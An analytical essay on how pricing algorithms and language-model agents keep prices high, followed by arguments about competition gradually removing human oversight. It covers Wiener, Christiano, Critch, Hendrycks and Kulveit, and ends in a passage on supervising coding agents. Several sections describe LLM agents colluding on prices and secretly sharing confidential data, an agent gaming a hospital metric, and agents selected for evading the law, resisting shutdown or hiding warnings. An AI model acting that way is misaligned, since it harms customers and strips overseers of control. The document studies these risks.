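The competitive profit is what each firm earns when both set their best price for a single period, given the other's price. The monopoly profit is what each would earn if they set prices together. If these were £100 and £150, a firm earning £125 would have a profit gain of 50 per cent. The average profit gain in the experiment was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

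To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to lower its price for one period. The other program then lowered its own price, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In over 95 per cent of cases, the program that cut its price first lost more in this price war than it had gained from the cut.

The programs priced much more competitively when they could not benefit from such a strategy. The profit gain dropped to 16 per cent when a pound of profit in the next period counted for only 35p, and it was also small when the programs could not remember past prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. Economists usually use such punishment to distinguish collusion from prices that are merely high.

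### Objections to the simulations

One objection is that this learning takes far too long. With moderate experimentation, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about 97 years if they changed prices every hour. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise much earlier, that firms can train programs in simulations before using them, and that other methods learn faster.

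Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested one of these methods in the same simulated market. Q-learning corrects one cell at a time, so what it learns about a price of £1.50 does not change its estimate for £1.51. Frick's programs used neural networks, so the result of charging one price also changed their estimates for similar prices. They could reach high prices supported by punishments in about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years of hourly changes, but the average profit gain was only about 30 per cent, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in just 36 per cent of tests. Another method reached a profit gain of over 80 per cent in about 5,000 periods, or seven months, but a competitor could easily have exploited its programs because they charged high prices whatever their rivals did.

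The simulated markets were also simple, with steady demand and a set of firms that seldom changed. Calvano and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time. When demand changed at random, the profit gain fell only to between 70 and 80 per cent. When a firm entered and left the market at random, the profit gain fell below 60 per cent, and price cuts were profitable much more often.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that the programs learned to punish. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market and also got high prices, on average about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They then switched off the learning and tested the programs. A one-period price cut was again unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But when they forced one program to raise its price, the other usually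 responded with a price cut too. In 89 per cent of pairs, the programs returned to the same pattern of prices from every possible starting point, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

The researchers also calculated the most profitable long-term plan against each program's fixed strategy. On average, this plan earned 17.5 per cent more than the program was earning. The programs had stopped experimenting before they could find it.

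Calvano and colleagues had also found that most pairs of programs returned to high prices from any starting point, but they took this as a sign of robust cooperation. After a small price cut, both programs cut further before recovering, which the researchers thought would not happen if prices were simply drifting back to a stable level. The 2026 results make this interpretation harder to defend, because an effective punishment should also deter the most profitable ways of undercutting.

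Customers pay the high price whichever side of the dispute is right, but the answer affects what might lower it. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had not trained together, prices fell to a level only 13 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. New competitors or retrained software might therefore lower prices, at least for a while. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that were new to each other and let them keep learning, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, but much of it returned in less than a tenth of the original training time.

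Experimentation seems to be crucial to whether pricing algorithms keep prices high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning firms can lock in high prices once they stop experimenting. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes research in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude. But a firm has a reason to stop experimenting, because random prices cost it money.

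### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations cannot show what happens in a real market. Clark and Ershov studied German petrol stations with Stephanie Assad and Lei Xu, and summarise the study in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). The stations must report their prices to a public database. AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, and its developers said that most customers let it run without human intervention.

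The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four kinds of behaviour:

- how often a station changed its price each day
- how quickly it reacted to competitors
- how strongly it responded to crude oil prices
- how strongly it responded to local weather

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

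Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that did not could be misleading, because a station might adopt it when its local market was already changing. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's head office may subsidise new technology for all its stations, for reasons unrelated to any one town.

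Adopting pricing algorithms raised stations' margins by about 15 per cent on average, and by much more where a station had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent when all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. For a station that had earned 8 cents a litre, that would add about 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 for a 50-litre tank. An earlier draft by Assad and co-authors gave lower figures, and found that margins in two-station markets did not change when only one station adopted.

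The effect was larger in competitive markets, which suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better, a station with no local rivals should have gained about as much as the others. Stations in markets where everyone adopted also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. This pattern resembles the punishments in the simulations. But Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same program.

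### How faster software can raise prices without collusion

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, offer an explanation that requires no learning or punishment. They tracked allergy medicine prices at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday mornings. The daily retailer charged 10 per cent more than the fastest one for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 per cent more.

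A small example shows how speed could produce this pattern. Two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing. Each sells ten units, minus one for every pound it charges, plus one for every pound its rival charges. Given its rival's price, a shop earns most by charging half the sum of that price and £10. If both shops set prices at the same time, each charges £10, sells ten units and earns £100.

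Now one shop buys software that applies this rule the moment its rival changes a price, while the other can change prices only once a week. The slow shop gains little by cutting its price, because the software will cut the fast shop's price in response. If the slow shop raises its price, the software will raise the fast shop's price by half as much.

| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
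|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at once | £10 | £10 | £100 | £100 |
| One shop has fast software | £15 | £12.50 | £112.50 | £156.25 |

Both shops earn more, and their customers pay £268.75 instead of £200 for the same 20 units. The fast shop also charges less, as in the data.

Delegating pricing to software can be profitable because the manager no longer makes the decision. The strategy depends on a slower rival believing that the shop will respond to every price cut. A manager could promise to match any cut, but might be asleep or decide that this week's isn't worth matching. Software that checks prices every hour makes the promise believable, so rivals pay more attention to it than they would to a person.

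Even the slow shop earns more than before, although less than its faster rival, whereas in share trading, traders who stayed slow lost money to faster ones. Brown and MacKay find that each firm would prefer to be either faster or slower than its competitors, so different speeds can persist.

They also show that when every firm has software that responds to rivals' prices, even simple rules, such as charging a fixed amount plus a fraction of the rival's price, can support prices as high as a cartel would set. They fitted a version of the model to the five retailers and estimate that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent. This estimate depends on their assumptions about how customers choose between retailers, and the gaps in the retailers' prices could also have other causes, such as customers who don't compare shops. But the model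 offers another explanation for the German results, since matching a rival's cuts can reduce competition even if nobody intends it as a punishment.

### Language models as price setters

A firm can have a language model set prices by describing the task in ordinary words, without long training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices against each other in a simulated market. The models soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

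*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) cites this work as evidence that instructions can steer language models towards collusion. It also cites research in which such agents secretly shared confidential information. These experiments largely remove the objection about training time, but they are weaker evidence about current models, which are far more capable. They also suggest that a shop owner could unknowingly push prices up with an innocent-looking instruction.

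### When people can choose whether to delegate

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who used the software, but *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) let participants choose whether to use it. The 300 participants played five pricing games in pairs, with a new partner for each game. Prices were whole numbers from 0 to 5, and the cheaper seller got all 60 customers, who would pay at most 4. If both sellers charged the same price, they shared the customers.

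The researchers offered some participants a program that had learned to charge 4 as long as the other seller did. If the other seller undercut it, the program charged 1 in the next round. Two sellers charging 4 earned 120 each per round, or 240 each over two rounds. A seller who undercut the program by charging 3 earned 180 in that round, but only 30 in the next if both then charged 1. That total of 210 was 30 less than the seller would have earned by continuing to charge 4.

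One group set all prices by hand. A second could hand over pricing to a program for a whole game, and a third could get its recommendations and override them. On average, 53 per cent of the second group used the program, compared with 82 per cent of the third. People were more willing to use it when they could still make the final decision.

In the first game, the average market price was 3.16 in the group that could hand over pricing completely and 2.52 in the group without the program. But by the fifth game, the group without the program had learned to cooperate and charged 3.12, while the group that could hand over pricing completely charged 2.72 and the group with recommendations charged 2.22. Whenever both sellers handed over pricing completely, the price stayed at 4, but this happened in only about a quarter of pairs after the first game. In the other pairs, people undercut the program,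 or cut prices along with it in a price war and did not raise them again when it did.

The right to override the software mattered here because participants used it, and customers would have benefited. But the participants had only one price to set and plenty of time. A manager with thousands of products might override the software much less often.

### The adoption equilibrium

Collina and colleagues study the same question mathematically. In their model, *N* firms sell identical goods that cost nothing to make. Each firm chooses a price between 0 and 1 in every round, and the firm with the lowest price gets all the customers. Each firm can use an AI agent or set prices by hand. They assume that people who price by hand learn from past rounds to minimise regret, like the bidding agents that Kolumbus and Nisan studied.

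The firms are in an adoption equilibrium if each earns at least as much with its agent as it would pricing by hand, given the strategies of the other firms' agents. This condition is weaker than requiring each agent to have the best possible strategy.

In a hypothetical market of ten firms whose agents all charge 1, each firm earns an average of 0.1 per round. If any firm charges less, the other agents switch to 0.1 permanently. A firm that returns to pricing by hand will soon undercut the others and trigger this switch. It can then win every customer by charging just under 0.1, but it still earns only about 0.1 per round. Each firm is therefore willing to keep its agent, although the market price would fall by about 90 per cent if one firm stopped using its agent.

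This happens because the agents can keep a firm from leaving only if leaving doesn't pay. If they continued to charge high prices after it left, it could undercut them slightly and take all the customers. A more complicated threat, in which the agents choose prices at random, can keep the price somewhat higher after a firm leaves. With the best such threat, the price is about

(1 + ln *N*) / *N*

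where ln is the natural logarithm. This comes to 0.85 with two firms, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. Collina and colleagues prove that no other scheme can do better by more than a constant factor, provided that the firm that leaves was earning no more than the median profit.

If several firms leave, neither this condition nor the strategies of the remaining firms matter. When *M* firms price by hand, the average market price is at most about *M* / *e*^(*M* − 1), where *e* is about 2.72. This limit is 0.74 for two such firms, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

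There are two exceptions. The price can stay close to 1 if the most profitable firm leaves, because the other agents may have been threatening one another while letting that firm undercut them slightly. Prices can also stay high if the remaining agents detect which firm has left and work out new strategies. The second may become more common, since modern agents can change their plans in response to events. The model also leaves out differences between products, which protect many real sellers from losing every customer to a slightly cheaper rival.

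In an adoption equilibrium, any firm could go back to setting its own prices, and customers would usually benefit if one did. But the firm would gain nothing, so each has a reason to leave pricing to its agent. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators pay attention to less profitable firms as well as market leaders.

### When competitors use the same software

Competing firms may also hand their pricing to the same company, which can then coordinate their prices directly, without waiting for separate programs to learn. In *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026) find that whether such an intermediary can change the outcome depends largely on whether it can punish a firm that leaves.

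In the earlier example of two shops, an intermediary could set both prices at £20, so that each shop earned £200 instead of £100. If the intermediary could not punish a shop for leaving, the other shop's price would stay at £20. The shop that left could then charge £15, sell 15 units and earn £225, so the arrangement would fail. But if the intermediary could cut the other shop's price to zero in response, the shop that left could earn at most £25, by charging £5, so both shops would prefer to stay.

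Even an intermediary with this power cannot change the outcome in some markets. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that this happens when, after suitable rescaling of the payoffs, each participant can guarantee itself a particular payoff by its own action and every other outcome lowers the total. Any alternative would then leave at least one participant worse off, and that participant would refuse to delegate. Ordinary price competition seldom meets this condition, because sellers can usually earn more in total by raising prices together.

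RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords, became the main test of how the law treats such arrangements. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023, in which plaintiffs argued that landlords had used the software to coordinate higher rents. In Harrington's (2024) account, RealPage said that many owners had previously set rents by simple rules of thumb, which would leave room for better software to raise profits without reducing competition, while the plaintiffs claimed that RealPage also raised profits by reducing competition between its customers, and that the landlords were complicit.

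American law does not automatically forbid competitors from behaving alike. Courts look for additional evidence, such as a firm acting against its own interest, according to *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025). For example, a landlord might choose less accurate software because competitors use it too.

The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. The settlement would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' confidential data to calculate a landlord's current rents. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least a year old, and it would have to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts. Landlords could still let the software set their rents, but it would use less information about their competitors.

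Two states went further than this settlement. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from using software that collects data from several owners and recommends rents. RealPage challenged the law in court as a restriction on speech. California's law took effect in January 2026 and applies to all industries. It prohibits shared pricing software only when competitors use it as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or when someone coerces another business into adopting the recommended price.

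These measures cover software or data that competitors share. A shop can still buy its own fast pricing program and set it to respond to prices on rivals' websites, which is all that Brown and MacKay's explanation requires.

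## Arguments that competition removes people from decisions, 1960 to 2026

Since 1960, several writers have argued that competition could remove people from decisions even if nobody wanted that result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from markets to governments and culture. Competition was only one of several pressures to hand over decisions, however. Advertisers handed over some because platforms changed the default settings, and many sellers did so because pricing software earned them more.

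Most of these arguments rest on similar premises. Software works faster or costs less to run when nobody stops to check it. Firms that keep checking therefore lose business to firms that don't, until few firms that check remain. By then, people can't easily bring the checking back. Each writer concentrates on a different part of this sequence, and evidence for one part may not support the rest.

### Machines too fast to correct

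In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued against the belief, common at the time, that makers can always correct their machine because it can do only what they put into it. His counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its strategy using records of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat the people who had written them.

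Even a machine that is less intelligent than people can work faster than they can understand what it is doing, so they may have a working off-switch but not know when to press it. Wiener compared people in this position to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who falls over because the body sends no signals about its position. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production, the owner could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

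In 2012, Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected their router at any moment but didn't understand what it was doing. Wiener had already warned that human slowness could nullify "effective control" of machines.

Wiener's bottle factory example does not involve competition. The owner could count the stock every week and lose little output. Wiener's remedy was similar, since he wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with the machines' performance. But he did not work through the case of an owner with faster rivals, who might lose customers by slowing down to check.

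### Replacing everyone at a profit

Scott Alexander's speculative 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company exists mainly to make a profit, but its inventor, staff and chief executive have their own aims, which also influence what it does. For instance, an engineer might refuse to approve a battery that could catch fire.

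In an example from the blog Slate Star Codex, a company replaces its inventor with a program that evolves new designs, its employees with robots, and finally its chief executive with an algorithm that runs the business. Each replacement is a good decision if the only goal is profit. As more companies do the same, economic activity gradually moves out of human control until it has no connection with people.

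Unlike Wiener's factory owner, who loses control by accident, the battery company's directors give it away in steps that they understand and approve. They also lose the engineer's reluctance to start fires, which they never wrote down, so the algorithm still pursues profit but without that restraint.

Shareholders can still instruct the company's agents to keep its engineers and accept a lower profit. Whether they can afford to depends on how strong the competition is. If the company makes £10 million a year, it can easily pay for a £1 million design team it doesn't strictly need. If rivals cut their prices until the company makes only £500,000, dismissing the team would triple its profit.

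Customers could also refuse to buy from such a company, but Kulveit and colleagues note that most customers get their money from work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. If companies stop paying wages, customers have less to spend and so less influence over what companies produce. Owning shares may not be enough to keep that influence either. They cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

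### Getting what people can measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano focused on the objectives that people give to software. In a passage of *What failure looks like* (2019) that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he predicts that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could cause a slow catastrophe.

Suppose a hospital tells an agent to shorten its waiting list. The agent could find ways to treat patients sooner, or it could make appointments harder to request. A weak agent would do a little of each, and staff might notice the complaints. A stronger one could find hundreds of small obstacles, each too minor to complain about, and the hospital's figures would look excellent. Wiener similarly worried that a military machine trained on war games might win on points with a policy that destroyed the country.

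Competition makes this worse when customers and investors see only the measured results. A hospital that spends money on better care without shortening its waiting list would look less efficient than its rivals. Christiano also warned that training can produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, as some firms or species do, and could come to dominate a system.

A well-designed agent could warn its principal about such problems. If it understood what the hospital really wanted, it would report that the list was shorter because sick people had given up. It might also solve Wiener's problem by explaining a fast process in time for someone to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and keep up with automated competitors.

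A warning helps when the principal didn't know about the problem and can bear the consequences of acting on it. In that case, the hospital's managers could change the objective. But if they already know that more checking would prevent mistakes and that they would lose a third of their patients by doing it, they may agree with the warning and still change nothing.

### Firms that trade faster without people

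The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) that automated firms could push people aside without any one firm being to blame. Kulveit and colleagues quote a later version of the argument, by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which firms are under pressure to automate their own work so that they operate faster, and to prefer dealing with other automated firms because those deals also go through faster.

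The second pressure can grow as more firms automate. For example, if an order for a car passes through four companies, and staff at each spend four hours reviewing it, the order takes 16 hours. If one company stops reviewing, the time falls by a quarter, to 12 hours. When only one company still reviews, it causes all of the remaining four-hour delay. Its customers then have a much stronger reason to replace it, even though its review takes no longer than before.

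In Critch and Russell's account, such companies eventually form a closed "production web" that no longer needs people as workers or customers. The companies then have no commercial reason to protect human well-being, and people cannot agree on when or how much to slow them down. A regulator could not blame any single firm, because each had only chosen faster suppliers. Much of the damage in the Flash Crash similarly came from how programs reacted to one another, though on a smaller scale.

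A preference for speed alone does not support this account. A chain of automated companies that ends with a family buying a car still depends on the family, and someone who expects to wait three weeks for a car will pay little to save 16 hours. In the trading speed race, by contrast, the first firm to arrive took the whole prize. Critch's argument is therefore most convincing where firms trade mainly with one another and small delays are expensive.

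### A game between two insurers

A small invented example shows when competition alone can remove human review. Two travel insurers use agents to settle claims, and staff review the agents' decisions. An insurer that drops review saves on wages, cuts its prices and attracts customers from its rival. If both drop it, neither attracts the other's customers, and both lose money on mistakes that their staff would have caught. Their yearly profits, in millions of pounds, are:

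| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 13 |
| **A drops review** | A 13, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

If B keeps review, A earns 13 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns 8 by dropping it and 6 by keeping it. A therefore earns more by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and an agent that warned the insurers about it would not change the payoffs.

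With a penalty of 4 for dropping review, each insurer now earns more by keeping it, whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps review, an insurer earns 9 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the insurer earns 4 by dropping it too and 6 by keeping it. Both insurers therefore keep review, and neither pays the penalty. A regulator that catches only half of offenders would need a fine of 8 to have the same effect on average. A penalty of 2.5 would be too small to keep review at both firms. Each would want to drop review if its rival kept it, but not if its rival had already dropped it, so one of the two would probably stop reviewing.

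The insurers might also keep reviewing claims without a regulator if they expect to compete for many years. Suppose each keeps review until the other drops it, then drops it for good. An insurer that drops review first gains 3 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. This doesn't pay if a pound of next year's profit is worth at least 60p today. But each insurer must be able to see whether its rival still reviews claims. Pricing programs can punish a price cut because prices are public, but rivals can't easily see review, which happens inside the company.

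If both insurers earned 11 after dropping review, there would be no dilemma, because each would still want to drop it and both would end up better off. That could happen if the agents made few mistakes and the review staff cost more than the mistakes they caught would have.

These numbers don't measure the effect on customers. Both insurers could earn 11 because their agents wrongly reject claims, which would harm travellers but leave the firms with no dilemma. Profits could also fall from 10 to 8 because competition makes the insurers pass their savings on in lower prices, which would benefit travellers.

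### When unchecked work makes checking harder

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies the same kind of game to people who use AI in their work. They can check its answers when the task requires it, or accept whatever looks good enough. The payoffs rank in the same order as the insurers' profits. A person does best by accepting answers while others check, second best when everyone checks, third best when everyone accepts, and worst when they are the only one who checks.

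Hila also describes how the payoffs might change as more people delegate. The benefit of delegating is

*U* = *P* / *C* + *r* × *n*

where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, *n* is the number of people who delegate, and *r* is what each person gains for every other user, for example from shared tools. Quality may rise at first, but it eventually falls as *n* grows, because unchecked errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

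Suppose a person's score is quality divided by effort. Someone who checks everything gets a quality of 100 for an effort of 10, and so scores 10. The first person to delegate gets a quality of 90 for an effort of 5, and so scores 18. Once everybody delegates, quality drops to 35 for the same effort, and doing what others do adds 2 to the score, so each person scores 9. By then the sources are full of errors, which raises the effort of checking to 12.5, so a lone checker scores only 8. Nobody gains by being the only one to go back to checking, although everyone would score 10 if they had all kept checking.

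Hila calls this delegation lock-in. It happens only if delegated work gets worse and checking also gets harder. If a lone checker still scored 10, people would start checking again as soon as delegation scored 9.

Hila considers two better outcomes. Enough people may care about accuracy or understanding to keep checking regardless of what others do. Alternatively, institutions could require people to disclose their use of AI and show their sources, with audits and penalties that change the payoffs. Small groups can sometimes agree on such rules just by talking, because members know one another and can easily spot someone careless. The model is conceptual and uses no data, so it cannot show which outcome is most likely.

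### Finding out which game a market is in

In the insurance example, both firms drop review whether they end up with 8 or 11, so the number of firms that have dropped it doesn't show whether they are in a dilemma. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how far delegation has gone, but not why it happened or whether firms regret it.

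Comparing profits before and after the whole market changes would be more useful. A researcher could compare similar local markets where all, some or none of the firms have dropped review. The study of German petrol stations made this kind of comparison for pricing software and found higher margins where every station had adopted it. Those stations were apparently in the position of insurers earning 11, and drivers paid the higher margins.

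Share trading looks more like the dilemma, because the firms competing on speed would together have been better off if none of them had raced. However, they were racing to buy faster equipment after people had already stopped approving each trade, so the race is only indirect evidence about human review.

Advertising is a less clear case. Advertisers that kept bidding by hand risked losing business to rivals, but competition between advertisers can't explain why Meta removed placement exclusions. Nobody has shown whether advertisers as a group now earn more or less than they would have with manual settings.

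Firms could also test whether competition stops them from reviewing decisions. An insurer could restore human review in a few randomly chosen regions and track its prices, mistakes and customer numbers there. If it loses no business in those regions, its managers dropped review for some other reason, such as habit or an exaggerated fear of rivals. The test would have to last long enough for customers to notice a difference in price.

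Records of AI assistant use can show how often people check the results, but rarely what they would lose by checking more.

### Which agents become common

The insurers decide whether to keep review. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, asks which agents will spread if firms keep copying the most successful ones. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI agents meet the three conditions for natural selection:

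- **Variation.** Firms adapt agents to different jobs and give them different goals and limits.
- **Retention.** New agents resemble earlier ones because developers copy and modify what worked.
- **Differential fitness.** Some versions spread faster than others.

Hendrycks expects people to check agents carefully at first. After months or years without needing to correct anything, they will drop the checks "in the name of efficiency" and set broader goals. Firms may also weaken the limits they set. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes earn more. Other firms will then weaken their limits too.

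Even a small advantage can be decisive after enough rounds of copying. Suppose 1 per cent of agents have weak limits, and their numbers grow 5 per cent faster than other agents' in each round. They become the majority after about 94 rounds, which would take most of a century at one round a year but less than two years at one a week.

Selection can also make agents harder to remove, even if nobody plans it. A company is more likely to switch off an agent that is easy to switch off than one tied into its daily operations, so the surviving agents will tend to be those that are difficult to do without. Hendrycks calls such agents "selfish" only in the biological sense that their behaviour helps them spread, whatever their intentions.

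The three conditions do not establish that harmful agents will outcompete others, because customers and laws also affect which agents spread. Suppose a law-abiding agent earns £100 a day and one that breaks the law earns £105. If the second has a 1 per cent chance each day of incurring a £1,000 fine, it earns £95 on average, and firms have a reason to copy the law-abiding one. Hendrycks recognises that usefulness helps an agent spread, and that global coordination could limit the competition that drives selection. The conclusion depends on whether harmful behaviour usually earns a firm more than it costs, which varies with how easily others can detect it.

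Competition could also discourage agents from giving warnings. Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful can help an agent spread. A manager tired of hearing about possible mistakes might switch to an agent that sounds more confident. An insurer that has to pay for those mistakes would have more reason to keep the agent that warns about them.

### From markets to governments

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people. People can influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need is much of the reason the systems serve people, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve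 them.

Their closest existing example is a state that gets most of its revenue from oil. Such a government needs less tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. A government that raised most of its money from AI companies might behave the same way.

They also describe some pressures on employers that the insurance game leaves out. Employers pay taxes on human labour and must follow rules on wages and safety, but they have few equivalent costs when they use AI systems. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while training a person takes years. Firms and students may stop investing in a skill before AI can replace it, because they expect AI to replace it soon. This makes people less competitive, so AI replaces them sooner.

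Voters could instruct governments to resist, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies that gain from automation can use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on it, which gives it economic power over them. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to draft laws and explain them.

This reply shows how voters could lose influence, but it doesn't show that they must. Retired people do little paid work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet politicians in democracies compete for their votes. A defender of the argument could answer that pensioners live among millions of workers whom the state still needs. No known democracy has had almost all its voters in the pensioners' position, so the oil states and the pensioners are both imperfect evidence of what would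 happen in one.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has objected that losing relative power need not harm people. Suppose people control 90 per cent of an economy worth 100. If AI increases the economy to 1,000 and people control only 20 per cent of it, their share is worth 200, more than twice as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could remain wealthy in this way, but still count the change as a great loss because people could no longer direct most of the economy's resources towards their own goals.

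They also describe how relative loss could turn into absolute loss. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and AI companies would compete for them. If total spending grows tenfold while the amount of land stays the same, land might cost ten times as much. People's 200 would then buy only as much land as 20 did before, down from the 90 they started with. People could have better medicine and entertainment and still be unable to afford a home. Barnett's objection is therefore weaker for goods in fixed supply than for goods that AI can make plentiful, unless laws protect people's access to the goods in fixed supply.

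**Slow institutions** could delay the removal of people from decisions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they call for institutional reform.

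If they are right, regulators and firms will have more time to find out what happens when people stop reviewing decisions. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the change being fast. Lawmakers can also be slow, and in Critch's supply chain the slowest company loses its customers. Slower change would therefore give people more time to respond, but incentives would still determine which way firms move.

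In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that Kulveit and colleagues pay too little attention to resistance. Their argument, Jedlička writes, includes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that could slow or reverse it. People organise when technology threatens their livelihoods. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects several paths instead of one global decline, because the European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of China's economy.

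Jedlička is right that the argument needs a clearer account of how people would respond. In the insurance game, a strike or protest could lead a government to introduce the penalty of 4. But differences between countries can weaken such a penalty. If only insurer A's government imposes it, A will keep review and earn 6, while B will still drop review and earn 13. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about countries that give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence.

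Jedlička also concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct effect, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth and inevitable decline, but doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed.

### Temporary dependence and permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, who can depend heavily on software and still be able to take decisions back. They may keep decision rights that work in practice, have other ways to do the job, or have institutions that can change the arrangement. For the loss to be permanent, humanity must lose both its influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and every realistic way of restoring it. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

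In the insurer example, the loss of human review can last without being permanent. Suppose both insurers have dropped review and each earns £8 million a year. Restoring it would cost each of them £5 million in hiring and training. If both restore it, each earns £2 million more a year and recovers the cost in two and a half years. If only one does, its profit falls to £6 million a year and it never recovers the cost. Neither will restore review alone, but an agreement or a law could still bring it back.

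That may change if they wait too long. If nobody in the industry remembered how to review claims and the cost rose to £50 million, the insurers would need 25 years to recover it, even if they acted together. The money might still be worth spending to protect customers, but fewer owners or politicians would choose to.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) makes a similar argument about governments. Officials who keep responding to visible crises have less time and money for long-term planning, so experts leave and the government relies more on AI. Below some level of expertise, rebuilding it costs more than institutions are willing to pay. In Sahoo's simulation, governments reach that point in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a formal way to contest AI decisions. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions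 and are not a forecast based on real governments.

The mechanism is plausible because people lose skills they don't use, as Bainbridge observed in industrial control rooms. But an insurer whose staff can no longer review claims can hire someone from a rival that still does it, or from a country that requires human review. The loss becomes much harder to reverse if every firm stops training reviewers at about the same time, which could happen if they all expect AI to take over the work.

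## How people supervise AI agents at work, 2023 to 2026

Programmers were among the first office workers to give whole tasks to AI agents. The companies that make these agents record how people use them, so programming offers the best evidence on whether people keep checking an agent's work as they get used to it. Experiments with planted mistakes help show how many errors people catch when they check.

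### From suggested lines to unattended work

In 2023, most programmers who used AI had it suggest the next few lines of code, which entered the program only if they accepted them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an early tool of this kind.

When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, it can search the program's files, edit several of them, run commands to test the result and continue until the tests pass. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 31 per cent of developers used agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59 per cent did.

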